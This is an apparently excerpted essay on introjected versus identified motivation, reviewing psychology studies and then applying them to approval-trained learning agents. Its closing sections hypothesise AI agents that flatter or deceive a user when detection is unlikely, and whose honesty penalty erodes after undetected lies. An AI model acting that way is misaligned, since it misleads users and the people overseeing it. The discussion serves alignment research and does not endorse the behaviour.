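The analysis included 2,374 parents, but fewer than 650 had usable recordings from more than one occasion, so much of the "change" is a comparison between different parents at different times. It is also unclear whether parents with more introjected regulation were more active at the first measurement. The article's statistical model shows 3.75 more minutes of activity for each point of introjected regulation, but the text reports no association.

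The study's main contribution is its finding that parents who valued exercise more did about five minutes more of it a day, while guilt had no such benefit. A device recorded the exercise, so the difference does not come from parents overstating how much they did.

Studies that follow people over time also tend to lose some of them, and those who leave tend to differ from those who stay. In *Does Motivation in Physical Education Have an Impact on Out-of-School Physical Activity*, Hutmacher, Eckelt and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,877 pupils in Luxembourg about sport, but 194 of them were missing from the second round. The missing pupils had scored lower than the others on identified and intrinsic reasons for exercising, but about the same on introjected ones. If people who don't value an activity are the first to drop out, researchers will underestimate how much valuing it matters. Among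 the pupils who stayed, each type of motivation tended to carry over between school sport and leisure.

### Religion and politics

Religion is a useful test case for wellbeing, because two believers can do the same things for different reasons. In *Two Types of Religious Internalization and Their Relations to Religious Orientations and Mental Health*, Ryan, Rigby and King (1993) asked Christians why they prayed, went to church and shared their faith. Mental health tended to be better among people with more identified reasons and worse among those with more introjected reasons.

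This suggests that wellbeing can depend on how a person holds a belief as well as on what the belief is. But the study can't show that introjected faith makes people unhappy. A depressed man may feel guilty about missing church because he feels guilty about most things.

The questions also didn't clearly separate the types of motivation. One reason for praying classed as introjected was that God would otherwise disapprove. Believers see God as a separate being, so this could equally be external regulation. Some identified reasons mentioned enjoying time with God, which is closer to intrinsic motivation. The comparison is therefore partly between people who fear God's disapproval and people who like praying, and we would expect the second group to be happier.

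In *Identified and Introjected Forms of Political Internalization*, Koestner, Losier and colleagues (1996) asked Canadians why they followed politics. Those with more identified reasons were more likely to look for information and to vote. Those with more introjected reasons relied more on the opinions of people important to them, were easier to persuade and had more mixed feelings about political outcomes.

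Suppose two women intend to vote in a referendum, one because she cares about the result and the other because she would feel like a bad citizen if she stayed at home. The first has a reason to find out what each side is proposing. The second has less reason to, because voting either way would satisfy her conscience, and she could just ask her brother how to vote.

Soenens and Vansteenkiste expect introjected commitments to be rigid, which seems to conflict with the finding that people with such commitments are easy to persuade. Both can be true if a person's commitment to act is separate from their opinion. The second woman might be quite unwilling to skip the vote but still be open to changing how she votes. Introjection may then keep people doing what is expected of them but leave them with little interest in whether they do it well.

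The same distinction appears in the workplace. Van den Broeck and colleagues report that introjection correlated .26 with affective commitment (staying with an employer out of attachment) and .45 with normative commitment (staying because one feels one ought to). For identification, the correlations were .46 and .38. Introjected employees may be as loyal as identified ones, but more out of obligation.

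### Pride and guilt

Much of the evidence against introjection may be evidence against guilt in particular. For example, the questionnaire that the English parents filled in measured introjection with statements such as "I feel like a failure when I haven't exercise[d] in a while". It had no statements about pride, so a parent who ran to feel superior to other people would have scored low.

Assor, Vansteenkiste and Kaplan compared two forms of introjected regulation in school and in sport. Acting to avoid guilt and shame correlated with worse outcomes than acting to feel proud and worthy. Seeking pride therefore seems less harmful, though its benefits are limited compared with those of identified regulation.

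Research on work only partly supports this. Van den Broeck and colleagues compared questionnaires according to how much they asked about avoiding bad feelings. The table shows the correlation between introjection and two measures of poor wellbeing, with the number of samples in brackets.

| Type of introjection questionnaire | Burnout | Distress |
|---|---|---|
| Only avoiding bad feelings | .37 (6) | .12 (2) |
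| Mostly avoiding bad feelings | .01 (2) | .04 (2) |
| Both avoiding bad feelings and seeking good ones | .06 (40) | .06 (34) |

The questionnaire with items only about guilt and feeling bad had a much stronger link with burnout than the others. But if guilt were the reason, the questionnaires that were mostly about avoidance should have the second-strongest link, and they have the weakest. The guilt-only questionnaire was also designed for teachers and covers particular tasks, such as marking or preparing lessons, so its stronger link could have something to do with teaching. The three types of questionnaire did not differ reliably in their link with distress.

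None of the work questionnaires measures pride on its own, so nobody can yet say how employees driven by pride alone would fare. Pride may also need to be divided into two kinds. Van den Broeck and colleagues cite research by Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins that distinguishes authentic pride, which people take in their achievements, from hubristic pride, which they take in being a superior sort of person. Hubristic pride has the worse associations. An employee who agrees that effort "makes me feel proud of myself" could mean either kind, but only hubristic pride clearly resembles the contingent self-worth that self-determination theorists warn about.

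### When identified people fail

People who care about an activity also feel worse when it goes badly. *The Differential Effects of Intrinsic and Identified Motivation on Well-Being and Performance* (Burton, Lydon and colleagues, 2006) compared students who studied because they found it interesting with students who studied because they thought it important. Intrinsic motivation predicted wellbeing regardless of marks. Identified regulation predicted better marks, but the more a student identified with studying, the more her wellbeing depended on how well she did.

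In another study, Burton and colleagues measured identification implicitly, without relying on students to state their reasons for studying. This measure predicted academic performance six weeks later, which makes it less likely that the link between identification and good marks comes only from students describing themselves flatteringly.

The dependence on marks fits poorly with self-determination theory, because it looks like the contingent self-worth that the theory treats as a sign of introjection. One possible explanation is that some of these students had mistaken their parents' ambition for their own.

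But the finding doesn't require any such mistake. Suppose a medical student who wants to treat patients fails anatomy. She is understandably miserable, because she may never become a doctor, whereas an introjected student would be miserable about herself. One could tell them apart by what consoles them. The identified student should cheer up if she learns that she can resit the exam and still qualify on time, but the introjected student may go on feeling stupid because she has still failed. Burton and colleagues' results fit either kind of student, since both would show the same fall in wellbeing after a bad mark.

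At work, identification has an average correlation of −.23 with distress, but the people in those samples were mostly still in their jobs. Identified employees could be happier than others in an ordinary year but more upset in a year when a project they believe in collapses, and researchers could not detect this from a single average correlation. To test it, they would need to measure people's reasons before a failure and then compare how introjected and identified people feel in the weeks after it.

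## Behaviour when nobody is watching

Introjected and identified regulation should both keep working when a person is alone, so her behaviour in private is a poor way to tell them apart, although people often use it to judge whether someone has really accepted a rule. Deci and colleagues describe a girl who studied very hard for a biology exam although nobody forced her to. She said she felt she had no choice, because she wanted to prove herself and live up to her family's standards, and she would presumably have studied just as hard with nobody watching.

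### Three tests

Being alone is easy to confuse with two other conditions that reveal more about a person's motivation:

- In the absence test, nobody else is present.
- In the secrecy test, nobody will ever find out.
- In the approval test, the people whose approval matters change their minds about the rule.

Suppose Erik fishes in a lake where anglers must throw back small trout, a rule his father taught him. He faces the absence test on a morning when he is alone on the lake, though a warden may check his bucket at the jetty. He faces the secrecy test if he can cook the fish on the far shore and bury the bones. He faces the approval test when his father and his fishing friends decide that the rule is fussy and start keeping small trout.

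The table shows what Erik should do with a small trout in each case, according to his reason for following the rule.

| Reason for following the rule | Nobody is at the lake | Nobody will ever find out | Father and friends drop the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| External: he wants to avoid their disapproval | Throws it back only if they might hear about it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Introjected: he would feel like a cheat | Throws it back | Probably throws it back | Unclear |
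| Identified: he wants the trout to recover | Throws it back | Throws it back | Throws it back, unless they give him a good reason not to |

Passing the absence test is weak evidence that Erik has internalized anything, since he may be thinking of the warden's report to the fishing club. The secrecy test is better at detecting external regulation. But, as with the son who might study law in secret, it shouldn't separate introjection from identification, because Erik always knows what he did.

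There are some reasons to doubt that introjection would survive complete secrecy. If self-esteem is a gauge of social acceptance, as Leary and Baumeister proposed, it might fall less when Erik's secret is safe. His shame may also depend on imagining his father's face, which could be harder when his father can't possibly find out. And because nobody else can measure the trout, he can protect his self-respect by deciding that it was nearly long enough. That excuse is less useful to an angler who cares about the fish stock, because the lake still has one fewer trout.

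Self-determination theory doesn't clearly predict what an introjected Erik would do in the approval test. He may keep feeling guilty, like the son who still applied for law after his parents had stopped caring. But if his guilt depends on what he thinks his father would say today, it should disappear quickly, and he might even feel silly for throwing fish back. The theory's definition of introjection favours continued guilt, but it doesn't specify how much the rule still depends on the people it came from.

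The approval test can also give a misleading result for identified regulation. If Erik wants the fish to thrive, and his father has read that the lake has too many small trout, Erik should start keeping the small ones. To use the test properly, researchers would need to change what people approve of without giving any new reason for or against the rule.

### Ego-involved persistence

The best evidence that introjection can motivate people when nobody is watching comes from three experiments that Richard Ryan, Richard Koestner and Edward Deci published in 1991. The experiments compared ego-involved participants, whose sense of worth depended on doing well, with task-involved participants, who focused on the task itself. Participants received positive feedback, feedback that did not confirm they had done well, or no feedback, and then had a free-choice period.

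| Experiment | Feedback | Who carried on longer when free to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | Task-involved participants |
| 2 | Did not confirm success | Ego-involved participants |
| 3 | Positive | Task-involved participants (a tendency) |
| 3 | None | Ego-involved participants (a tendency) |

A natural explanation is that ego-involved people wanted to prove themselves. Those who heard that they did well had done so and could pick up a magazine, while those who heard nothing, or nothing reassuring, still felt they had to prove themselves.

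In the first two experiments, the task-involved participants reported the enjoyment and sense of choice that normally go with intrinsic motivation. The ego-involved participants did not, so interest doesn't explain why they carried on. Continuing without an observer, much enjoyment or a sense of choice is close to what the theory means by introjection.

Later experiments with competitions gave similar results. In *Competitively Contingent Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, Vansteenkiste and Deci (2003) had participants compete at puzzles for a $3 reward. The losers showed more ego-involved persistence than people who had won or had not competed. The researchers also told some participants beforehand that solving three of the four puzzles would put them ahead of 70% of earlier participants. Losers who met this standard were more intrinsically motivated than losers who were not given one. Johnmarshall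 Reeve and Deci had already found ego-involved motivation among losers in 1996. The result has therefore appeared in more than one study, but Deci took part in all of this research, so replications by unconnected researchers would be stronger evidence than another from his group.

These experiments don't test how people behave in secret, because a participant could still expect the experimenter to come back and ask how she had done. They also concern achievement, where a person can prove herself and stop. A rule such as throwing back small trout is different because Erik can break it again tomorrow, so yesterday's honesty may not settle whether he is a cheat. We can't assume that he would stop following an introjected rule as soon as someone praised him for it.

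### Answers given in public and in private

Psychologists who study prejudice have compared more directly what people say in front of others with what they say in private. In 1998, Ashby Plant and Patricia Devine published two scales that measure why people try to respond without prejudice towards Black people. The internal scale measures how important being unprejudiced is to them personally, and the external scale measures how much they are trying to avoid others' disapproval. Scores on the two were almost unrelated (the average correlation was −.14 across four samples), so a person can have both motives, either one or neither.

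*The Bogus Pipeline and Motivations to Respond Without Prejudice* (Plant, Devine and Brazy, 2003) summarises research in which non-Black participants reported how far they agreed with stereotypes of Black people, some anonymously and others directly to the experimenter.

| Internal motivation | External motivation | Agreement with stereotypes in private | Agreement with stereotypes in public |
|---|---|---|---|
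| High | High or low | Low | Low |
| Low | High | Higher than in public | Lower than in private |
| Low | Low | Fairly high | Fairly high |

Only the people who mainly wanted to avoid disapproval gave different answers in private, as we would expect of external regulation. The comparison is close to a secrecy test because the private answers were anonymous.

The behaviour of people with high internal motivation is much harder to interpret. Plant and colleagues consider whether these people are merely complying with social norms, and comply in private out of habit. They think this is unlikely because people with high internal motivation feel more guilty and self-critical when they fall short of their own standards, while people with low internal motivation do not. But guilt also makes people with introjected motivation follow a norm. The finding is therefore good evidence against external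 regulation, but it does not show whether these people have introjected the norm or identified with it.

The two scales therefore match the distinction between introjected and identified regulation poorly. The external scale mostly measures external regulation, the internal scale mostly measures identified regulation, and neither measures introjection separately. One item on the internal scale is about whether being unprejudiced is important to a person's self-concept. Someone could agree with it because she believes in equality or because she would despise herself if she turned out to be a racist. *Prejudice Control and Interracial Relations* (2009) nevertheless describes internally motivated people as self-determined and concludes that they control prejudice effectively across situations. The conclusion may be right, but some of those people may be controlling their prejudice through shame.

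For the 2003 study, Plant and colleagues chose students from the top and bottom 30% on each scale. The bottom group for internal motivation averaged 5.92 on a scale from 1 to 9, so they leaned slightly towards agreeing that being unprejudiced mattered to them. The study therefore compared people who cared a great deal with people who cared somewhat. Bamberg and Verkuyten (2022) studied a wider public in *Internal and external motivation to respond without prejudice*, sorting 1,745 people in Germany and 1,645 in the Netherlands into four subgroups according to their mix of the two motives.

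### A machine that seems to detect prejudice

The 2003 study also included the reverse of a secrecy test, called the "bogus pipeline". In this technique from the early 1970s, researchers connect participants to a machine and convince them that it can detect their true attitudes. The machine can't do this, but people who believe it works have no reason to hide anything. When Harold Sigall and Richard Page used the technique in 1971, white participants attributed more negative traits to Black people than they did without it. Many psychologists concluded that people's ordinary answers were polite lies.

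Plant and colleagues suspected that this was unfair to some participants. A man may sincerely reject a stereotype but know that it still comes to mind. If he thinks the machine will detect his reactions, he will reasonably expect it to show some bias. The researchers therefore expected people with both high internal and high external motivation to agree with stereotypes more on the machine than in private, and to feel guilty about it. If everyone had simply been lying, all participants should have reported more prejudice on the machine, without feeling guilty.

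Plant and colleagues assigned 189 students to answer in public, in private or on the machine, and left out nine who doubted that the machine worked. The effect of the setting depended on the students' motives. The researchers consider the results consistent with their view that private answers show what people believe, while answers on the machine show what bias people think they have. On this view, people who answer differently in two settings are not always pretending, and a person's habits can conflict with the values she endorses. Both points matter when inferring motives from how people's behaviour changes when they expect someone to check.

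### Responses that are hard to control

People have less control over a split-second reaction than over their answers to a questionnaire. Devine, Plant and colleagues measured such reactions in three studies published in 2002. One study used a priming task, which measures whether seeing a face speeds up responses to good or bad words. The other two used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people can sort Black and white faces together with good and bad words.

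People with high internal and low external motivation showed less bias than everyone else, including people high in both. Plant and colleagues connect this with Ryan and Connell's idea that the more fully people internalize a value, the less they feel that others are forcing it on them and the more consistently they act on it. On that reading, people high in both motivations have only partly internalized the norm, so they would be the closest match in this research to people with introjected regulation.

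The resemblance is limited, though, because a high external score means that someone wants to avoid other people's disapproval, and the scale doesn't measure whether they would feel ashamed in private. It is also uncertain whether the motive causes the bias or the bias causes the motive. People who notice stereotypes coming to mind may worry more about saying something offensive, which would raise their external scores.

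*Accounting for Successful Control of Implicit Racial Bias*, by Gonsalkorale and colleagues, examines why people with high internal and low external motivation show less implicit bias. A statistical model of their responses suggested that they had weaker biased associations and were better at identifying the right response. They may therefore have less bias to suppress, so their behaviour would depend less on effort when they are tired or in a hurry.

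The pattern appeared in three studies with two kinds of test, so it is better supported than a single result. However, different measures of implicit bias correlate only weakly, and a difference of milliseconds in sorting words is weak evidence of how someone would treat a job applicant. These studies concern control over quick reactions, so they provide no direct evidence about what people choose to do when nobody can find out.

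### Messages that put people under pressure

In *Ironic Effects of Antiprejudice Messages*, Legault, Gutsell and Inzlicht (2011) found that social pressure to reduce prejudice can be worse than no pressure. This is surprising if pressure makes people introject a norm, because they would then enforce it on themselves, and we might expect at least a moderate benefit. The researchers gave 103 non-Black students in Toronto one of three texts: a brochure that explained why reducing prejudice is worthwhile and emphasised choice, a brochure that urged readers to combat prejudice and comply with social norms, or only a definition of prejudice.

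On a questionnaire about racism, students who read the brochure about choice expressed less prejudice than those who read the definition, and students who read the brochure about norms expressed more. In a second experiment, 109 students agreed or disagreed with statements designed to bring one type of motivation to mind, and then wrote a few sentences about it. Average prejudice scores were 3.71 after statements about enjoying and valuing diversity, 4.04 after neutral questions and 4.43 after statements about obligation. Scores on the Implicit Association Test followed the same order.

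The second experiment comes closer to manipulating introjection, but it mixes introjection with external regulation. Of the eight statements about obligation, two mention guilt or shame, four mention social norms or other people's disapproval, and two say what people should do. The other set of statements mixes identified reasons with intrinsic ones, such as finding it fun to meet people from other cultures. The experiment therefore compares controlled with autonomous motivation and cannot show the effect of guilt alone.

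The first experiment also gives little sign that the pressuring brochure changed why students wanted to avoid prejudice. Legault and colleagues subtracted controlled from self-determined motivation, so higher scores mean relatively more self-determined motivation. The average was 1.76 after the brochure about choice, but nearly the same after the brochure about norms (−2.54) as after the definition (−2.57). Legault and colleagues suggest that pressure directly provoked defiance, as people tend to push back when someone threatens their freedom. That is plausible, but a person who defies a norm has not introjected it, so the finding is better read as a sign that pressure can fail to produce even introjection.

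The evidence that pressure backfires is also not very strong. Each condition had about 35 students, and two of the three comparisons between pressure and no pressure were only just significant, with p-values of about .04. A far larger experiment on social distancing, reported in 2022 by Nicole Legate, Thuy-vy Nguyen and colleagues, found weaker effects. Its 25,718 participants in 89 countries read a supportive message, a shaming message or no message. The shaming message increased controlled motivation, but neither message changed autonomous motivation or what people intended to do.

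The benefits of autonomy support may also depend on the audience. Parker found in *Fostering Internal Motivation to Respond Without Sexism* that people became more internally motivated to avoid sexism after learning about its harms in a way that supported their autonomy and competence. But this happened only among participants who scored low on social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others, so the approach may not work on the people who most need persuading. Self-determination theory can accommodate this result, since autonomy support leaves people free to reject a reason.

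### Cheating and giving in secret

Economists run the secrecy test by asking participants to roll a die in private and paying them according to the number they report. No one can tell whether a particular person lied, but if far more than a sixth of participants report the best-paid number, some of them must have lied.

In a well-known version from 2013, Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi estimated that about 39% of participants were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as possible. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies of this kind in 2019 and found that people gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have made by lying. This result is much firmer than those about prejudice because it is based on how much money people took rather than how they described themselves, and because many independent researchers have obtained it.

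People therefore often keep a rule when nobody can catch them, which is hard to explain by external regulation alone. But the researchers didn't measure participants' reasons in terms of self-determination theory. A woman who rolls a two and reports a two may think honesty is important, or she may want to avoid feeling like a liar.

Abeler and colleagues also concluded that people care about being honest and about being seen as honest. The second motive can affect what people report even when nobody else sees the die, because an experimenter may look doubtful when someone claims the best number. To remove that motive, an experiment has to convince participants that nobody will suspect them of lying, as well as that nobody will know what they rolled.

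Excuses also affect whether people lie. In 2011, Shaul Shalvi and colleagues let participants roll a die several times but paid them according to what they reported for the first roll. The reports suggested that many people gave their best roll instead. Having seen a six apparently made it easier to claim one, much as Erik decides that his trout is nearly long enough. This is easier to explain if people want to feel honest than if they are concerned with telling the truth. It could also mean that they value honesty only weakly.

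An experiment on generosity also suggests that guilt can depend on what others know. In 2006, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes gave participants $10 that they could share with a stranger. Before the stranger heard about the game, participants could instead take $9 and leave, and the stranger would get nothing and never learn there had been money to share. About a third left. When the stranger wouldn't have been told where any shared money came from, hardly anyone gave up $1 to leave.

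Participants who took the $9 can't have been trying to help the stranger, who got nothing. They also gave up a dollar by not keeping the whole $10, so they weren't just trying to get the most money. The most likely explanation is that they wanted to avoid disappointing someone who knew about the choice. If they felt guilt, it depended on another person knowing about the choice, and secrecy relieved it. But the samples were small, and how people feel in a brief meeting with a stranger may differ from how they feel about a rule they learned from their parents.

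Studies that do measure motivation more often ask students whether they have cheated than observe them doing it. This is a particular problem for introjection, because a student who would be ashamed to cheat may also be ashamed to admit it, even to herself. Introjected regulation could then appear to prevent cheating when it only stops students from admitting it. Researchers could avoid this by giving students a questionnaire that scores guilt and importance separately as reasons for being honest, then having them roll the die a few weeks later.

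### Private and public moral identity

Karl Aquino and Americus Reed drew a related distinction in 2002. They asked people to imagine someone with traits such as being caring, fair, honest and generous, and measured two aspects of moral identity. Internalization is how central these traits are to a person's view of herself, and symbolization is how much she displays them to others, for instance through her clothes, hobbies and memberships. Self-determination theory uses "internalization" more broadly.

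Both aspects were related to how much people said they volunteered. When Aquino and Reed looked at actual donations to a food drive, only the private aspect predicted giving. This difference between what people reported and what they did is a good reason to prefer objective outcomes.

In 2013, Karen Page Winterich and colleagues published two studies of how the two aspects of moral identity combine in volunteering. People whose moral identity was privately important tended to volunteer whether or not they would get recognition. Among people for whom it was less important, those who liked to display moral traits were more willing to volunteer if others would recognise it. This resembles the results for prejudice, where people with mainly external motives also changed their behaviour to suit the audience.

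The private scale has the same weakness, because it combines caring about being good with feeling good about oneself. One statement says that having these traits would make a person feel good. Another says that she would be ashamed to have them, and disagreeing with it counts towards moral identity. A man who gives to charity because he would otherwise feel worthless might score as highly as a man who gives because he wants children to have enough to eat.

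Unrecognised volunteering isn't secret either, because the charity and the other volunteers know who turned up. Winterich and colleagues show what happens when people expect less credit, which is only part of what a test of secret behaviour would require.

### When other people change their minds

Researchers seem to have rarely run the approval test with a separate measure of introjection. We could learn the most from this test about how introjected and identified regulation differ, because guilt and conviction can both persist when a person is alone and may both persist when the behaviour is secret.

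In a 1991 experiment by Fletcher Blanchard and colleagues, students condemned racism more strongly after hearing another student condemn it, and less strongly after hearing another student condone it. The opinions people express can therefore shift with what those around them approve of. But the other student was not someone whose esteem the participants had long depended on, and the researchers did not ask whether participants' original views came from guilt or conviction.

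*The motivation to express prejudice* reports seven studies with more than 6,000 people, some of whom wanted to express prejudice. The internal and external versions of this motive were harder to separate where social norms forbade prejudice than where they allowed it. This suggests the social climate affects how motives show up in questionnaires. But the paper compares attitudes towards different groups, so it doesn't show what one person does after the people around her change their minds.

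A better study could follow vegetarians in the same circle of friends. Suppose Ines avoids meat because she cares about animals, and Tom avoids it because he would feel weak if he gave in. Researchers would measure both reasons while all the friends were still vegetarian. If most of the friends later returned to eating meat, only because they were tired of cooking separately, the researchers could record what Ines and Tom ate at home. Ines should still avoid meat. If Tom did too, his guilt would have become independent of his friends' approval. If he started eating meat and felt relieved, his guilt would seem to have depended on his friends' current opinion, even at home.

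## Which style an approval-based reward would produce in a learning agent

Engineers train some computer programs by reinforcement learning. The program, called an agent, tries actions and receives a number called a reward, and training makes actions that earned high rewards more likely. A reward is approval-based if it is higher when people approve of the agent or of what it did. An agent trained this way is in some ways like a child whose parents are warmer when she behaves as they wish. The agent might introject the standards people judge it by, identify with those standards, or do neither.

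### The reward and the motive

The reward that trains an agent can differ from the motive it ends up with. If a woman gives her dog a biscuit whenever it comes to her, the same training may lead the dog to come because it expects a biscuit, out of habit, or because it has grown fond of her.

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting a reward without doing the task to doing the task without a reward. In his example, the agent would choose the reward over pizza. Turner doesn't expect training to produce such agents by default, because a reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that thinking may have been about pizza rather than reward. In a 2023 note, he limited the claim to methods that directly adjust an agent's tendencies to act, without a model of the world to plan with, so it doesn't cover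 an agent that predicts its own rewards and plans how to get them.

Knowing a rule is also different from having a motive to follow it. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) points out that punishment gives an agent both evidence that a rule exists and a reason to follow it. An agent with no motive of its own to follow rules could know them all and comply only because it expects punishment for breaking them.

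### What each style would mean for an agent

Nobody knows whether a learning agent can feel guilt or willingness, so the definitions from self-determination theory don't apply to it directly. But introjected and identified regulation roughly correspond to differences in what an agent's choices depend on.

| Style | What the agent's choice depends on | What would change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
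| External | A prediction of how its approvers will react | Finding out that they will never know |
| Introjected | A learned evaluator inside the agent that marks down any plan its approvers would dislike | A weaker evaluator, or one that has learned new tastes |
| Identified | A value that the agent places on the approved trait itself, such as honesty | Evidence that the trait doesn't achieve what the agent values it for |

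*Governance by Design* (2026) suggests two signs that an agent has genuinely internalized a norm. It should resist hidden instructions that contradict the norm, as a person with firm values resists peer pressure. It should also respond differently to moral criticism and to arbitrary pressure. These signs may help show that a norm influences the agent, but they don't distinguish introjection from identification. An agent with a rigid inner evaluator could also resist contrary instructions, and an agent that had only learned what people disapprove of would also take moral criticism more seriously than arbitrary pressure.

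### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and serve only as an illustration. Rosa wants to open a café and asks an agent to review her plan, which is bad. An honest report earns the agent a reward of 0.6, because Rosa is grateful but disappointed. A flattering report earns 1 if she doesn't see through it and −1 if she does, which happens with probability p. The average reward for flattery is therefore:

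(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

An agent that plans for approval will flatter her when 1 − 2p is greater than 0.6, which means when p is below 0.2.

A second agent has an inner evaluator that subtracts 0.5 from the value of any plan to flatter. Even when Rosa is certain not to notice (p = 0), flattery is worth only 0.5 to this agent, so it gives the honest report. But suppose each undetected lie weakens the penalty by 10%, because nothing bad follows. After three such lies, the penalty has fallen to about 0.36, so undetectable flattery is worth about 0.64 and the agent prefers it. The agent wouldn't have chosen those first three lies, but it could have told them while trying actions at random, as learning agents often do.

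A third agent gives honesty a value of 1.2 on top of any approval it brings. It differs most clearly from the other two if Rosa comes to prize flattery, so that an honest report earns 0 and a flattering one earns 1 with no risk. The table shows what each agent does and the values it places on honesty and flattery, in that order.

| Situation | Plans for approval | Has an inner penalty | Values honesty |
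|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa sees through half of all flattery (p = 0.5) | Honest (0.6, 0) | Honest (0.6, −0.5) | Honest (1.8, 0) |
| Rosa never sees through it (p = 0) | Flatters (0.6, 1) | Honest (0.6, 0.5) | Honest (1.8, 1) |
| The same, after three undetected lies | Flatters (0.6, 1) | Flatters (0.6, 0.64) | Honest (1.8, 1) |
| Rosa prizes flattery | Flatters (0, 1) | Flatters (0, 0.5) | Honest (1.2, 1) |

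At p = 0.5, all three agents are honest and earn the same reward, so training under those conditions can't favor one over another. A developer who saw only these reports would also have no reason to prefer one.

The third agent's advantage comes partly from the size of the numbers, since a permanent penalty of 1.2 would also keep the second agent honest in every row. A difference that doesn't depend on size appears if the agents can also say nothing, which earns 0, and the effort of writing an honest report subtracts 0.1 from the reward. If Rosa prizes flattery, an agent with a permanent penalty of 1.2 will say nothing, since it only has to avoid lying, but the agent that values honesty will still tell her the café is likely to fail.

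### Agents that reward themselves

Researchers have built a few models of how an agent could keep following a standard after the people who taught it have left. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) placed an agent in a small grid with three obstacles and a green square. A simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for reaching the square, and each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 rounds, the caregiver left but the training continued. The agent soon stopped reaching the square.

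The agent need not have been seeking approval, although its behaviour looks like external regulation. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it with PPO, one of the methods Turner's argument covers. Once the caregiver had gone, every step forward brought a penalty and nothing brought a reward, so further training removed the habit that earlier training had built. If training had stopped when the caregiver left, the agent would have kept the habit. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes agents that stop learning after training from continual learners such as people. An agent's behaviour without its approver therefore depends on both its motive and whether it is still learning. Similarly, the inner penalty in Rosa's case can wear away only in an agent that learns from its undetected lies.

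Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then added a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards and supplied its own when the caregiver was absent. The agent kept reaching the square as often as it would have with the caregiver present. After practising with one obstacle, it also used its inner rewards to improve in grids with five, and did about as well as an agent that still received rewards from the caregiver.

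The second network is a fairly close counterpart to introjection, because it copies another person's verdicts and applies them when that person is away. It doesn't examine the rule it copies, which fits the image of swallowing a rule whole. The copy can also be inaccurate. When the researchers trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to go round in loops, which earned it more and more inner reward while it reached the square less often. The inner rewards also apply only while the caregiver is away. If the caregiver came back with different tastes, the agent would start learning those, so it would fail the approval test that Erik faces when his father stops caring about small trout.

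Other models leave out the step in which approval becomes an inner standard. The agents in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024) gain 0.5 when they keep a norm and lose 0.5 when they break it. The designers set these amounts in advance, so the model can show what an inner penalty does but not how an agent might acquire one. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), each agent learns to predict what its group disapproves of and receives an inner reward for disapproving of the same things. This makes it enforce the group's norms on others, but its own compliance still depends on others punishing it.

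### Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, treats the human brain as a learner with built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. He thinks ordinary reinforcement learning lacks one of these, which he calls Approval Reward. It makes the real or imagined approval of admired people rewarding.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) explains how an approval-based reward would work. Suppose Priya is talking to an older colleague she admires. Her brain produces a reward if the colleague seems pleased with her and a penalty if the colleague seems annoyed. It then comes to react the same way in similar situations, including when Priya is alone and only imagines what her colleague would think. Byrnes suspects this happens thousands of times a day in most people. He also thinks it explains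 why people take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching.

According to Byrnes, the reward has this effect because it responds to thoughts. He contrasts this with the case of a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button after noticing that the robot has followed a rule. That reward depends only on what the owner sees, so he expects the robot to come to want to be noticed following rules. Priya's brain, however, can penalize her for planning to cheat before she has done anything that anyone could notice.

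Byrnes uses this to explain why socially admired desires come to feel like one's own:

1. A person can have an attitude to her own desires. Priya may want cake and wish she didn't, or dislike studying and wish she enjoyed it.
2. In an agent without Approval Reward, such attitudes follow from the desires themselves. An agent that wants cake has reason to keep wanting it, since wanting cake is how it gets cake.
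3. With Approval Reward, the thought of being someone who wants a certain thing is pleasant or unpleasant according to what admired people would think of such a person.
4. Priya's friends admire people who study, so she regards studying as what she really wants and cake as an urge that gets in the way.

The desires we endorse are therefore, by and large, those that would impress our friends and idols if they could read our minds.

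If Byrnes is right, approval contributes to identified values as well as introjected ones. This is compatible with self-determination theory as an account of where values come from, because the theory classifies values only by whether a person endorses them now. But his account implies that Priya's endorsements may shift when the people she admires change their minds, and that she may welcome the change as personal growth. She would feel no pressure at any point, and her questionnaire answers would indicate identified regulation, even though her values still depended on other people's opinions.

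The theory of Approval Reward is speculative. It relies on hypothesized groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and Byrnes acknowledges that he hasn't worked out all the details. He expects reinforcement learning agents to have no Approval Reward unless programmers put it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. Language models may behave as if they had it because they learn by imitating people.

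### The imagined admirer

Some researchers have hoped to make an agent safe by having it do what people would approve of. In *Act based agents*, Paul Christiano discusses this idea for systems that follow a user's short-term preferences about what to do next. He argues that such an agent could cope with quite large errors, since it needs only the vaguest understanding of people to see that its user wouldn't approve of being killed. Its drawback is that it has only as much foresight as the user.

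An approval-directed agent must also avoid winning approval by deception. In 2018, Abram Demski described a way to do this, in which the agent judges each plan by what a person would think of it now. Such an agent should reject a plan to brainwash her, because she currently hates the idea. An agent that instead seeks the highest rating she will give in the future has a reason to brainwash her.

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes argues that human pride already works like this. (IDA is a training method that Christiano proposed and Byrnes doubts.) In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so the plan immediately feels bad to him. This makes Alex less likely to deceive Hugh, though he might still do it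 if he had a strong enough reason.

The plan feels bad to Alex because of what someone else would think of it, so the imagined Hugh is more like an introject than an identified value. He corresponds to the inner penalty in Rosa's case. This suggests that introjection, even if it is a poor way for a person to live, could be quite useful to build into an agent.

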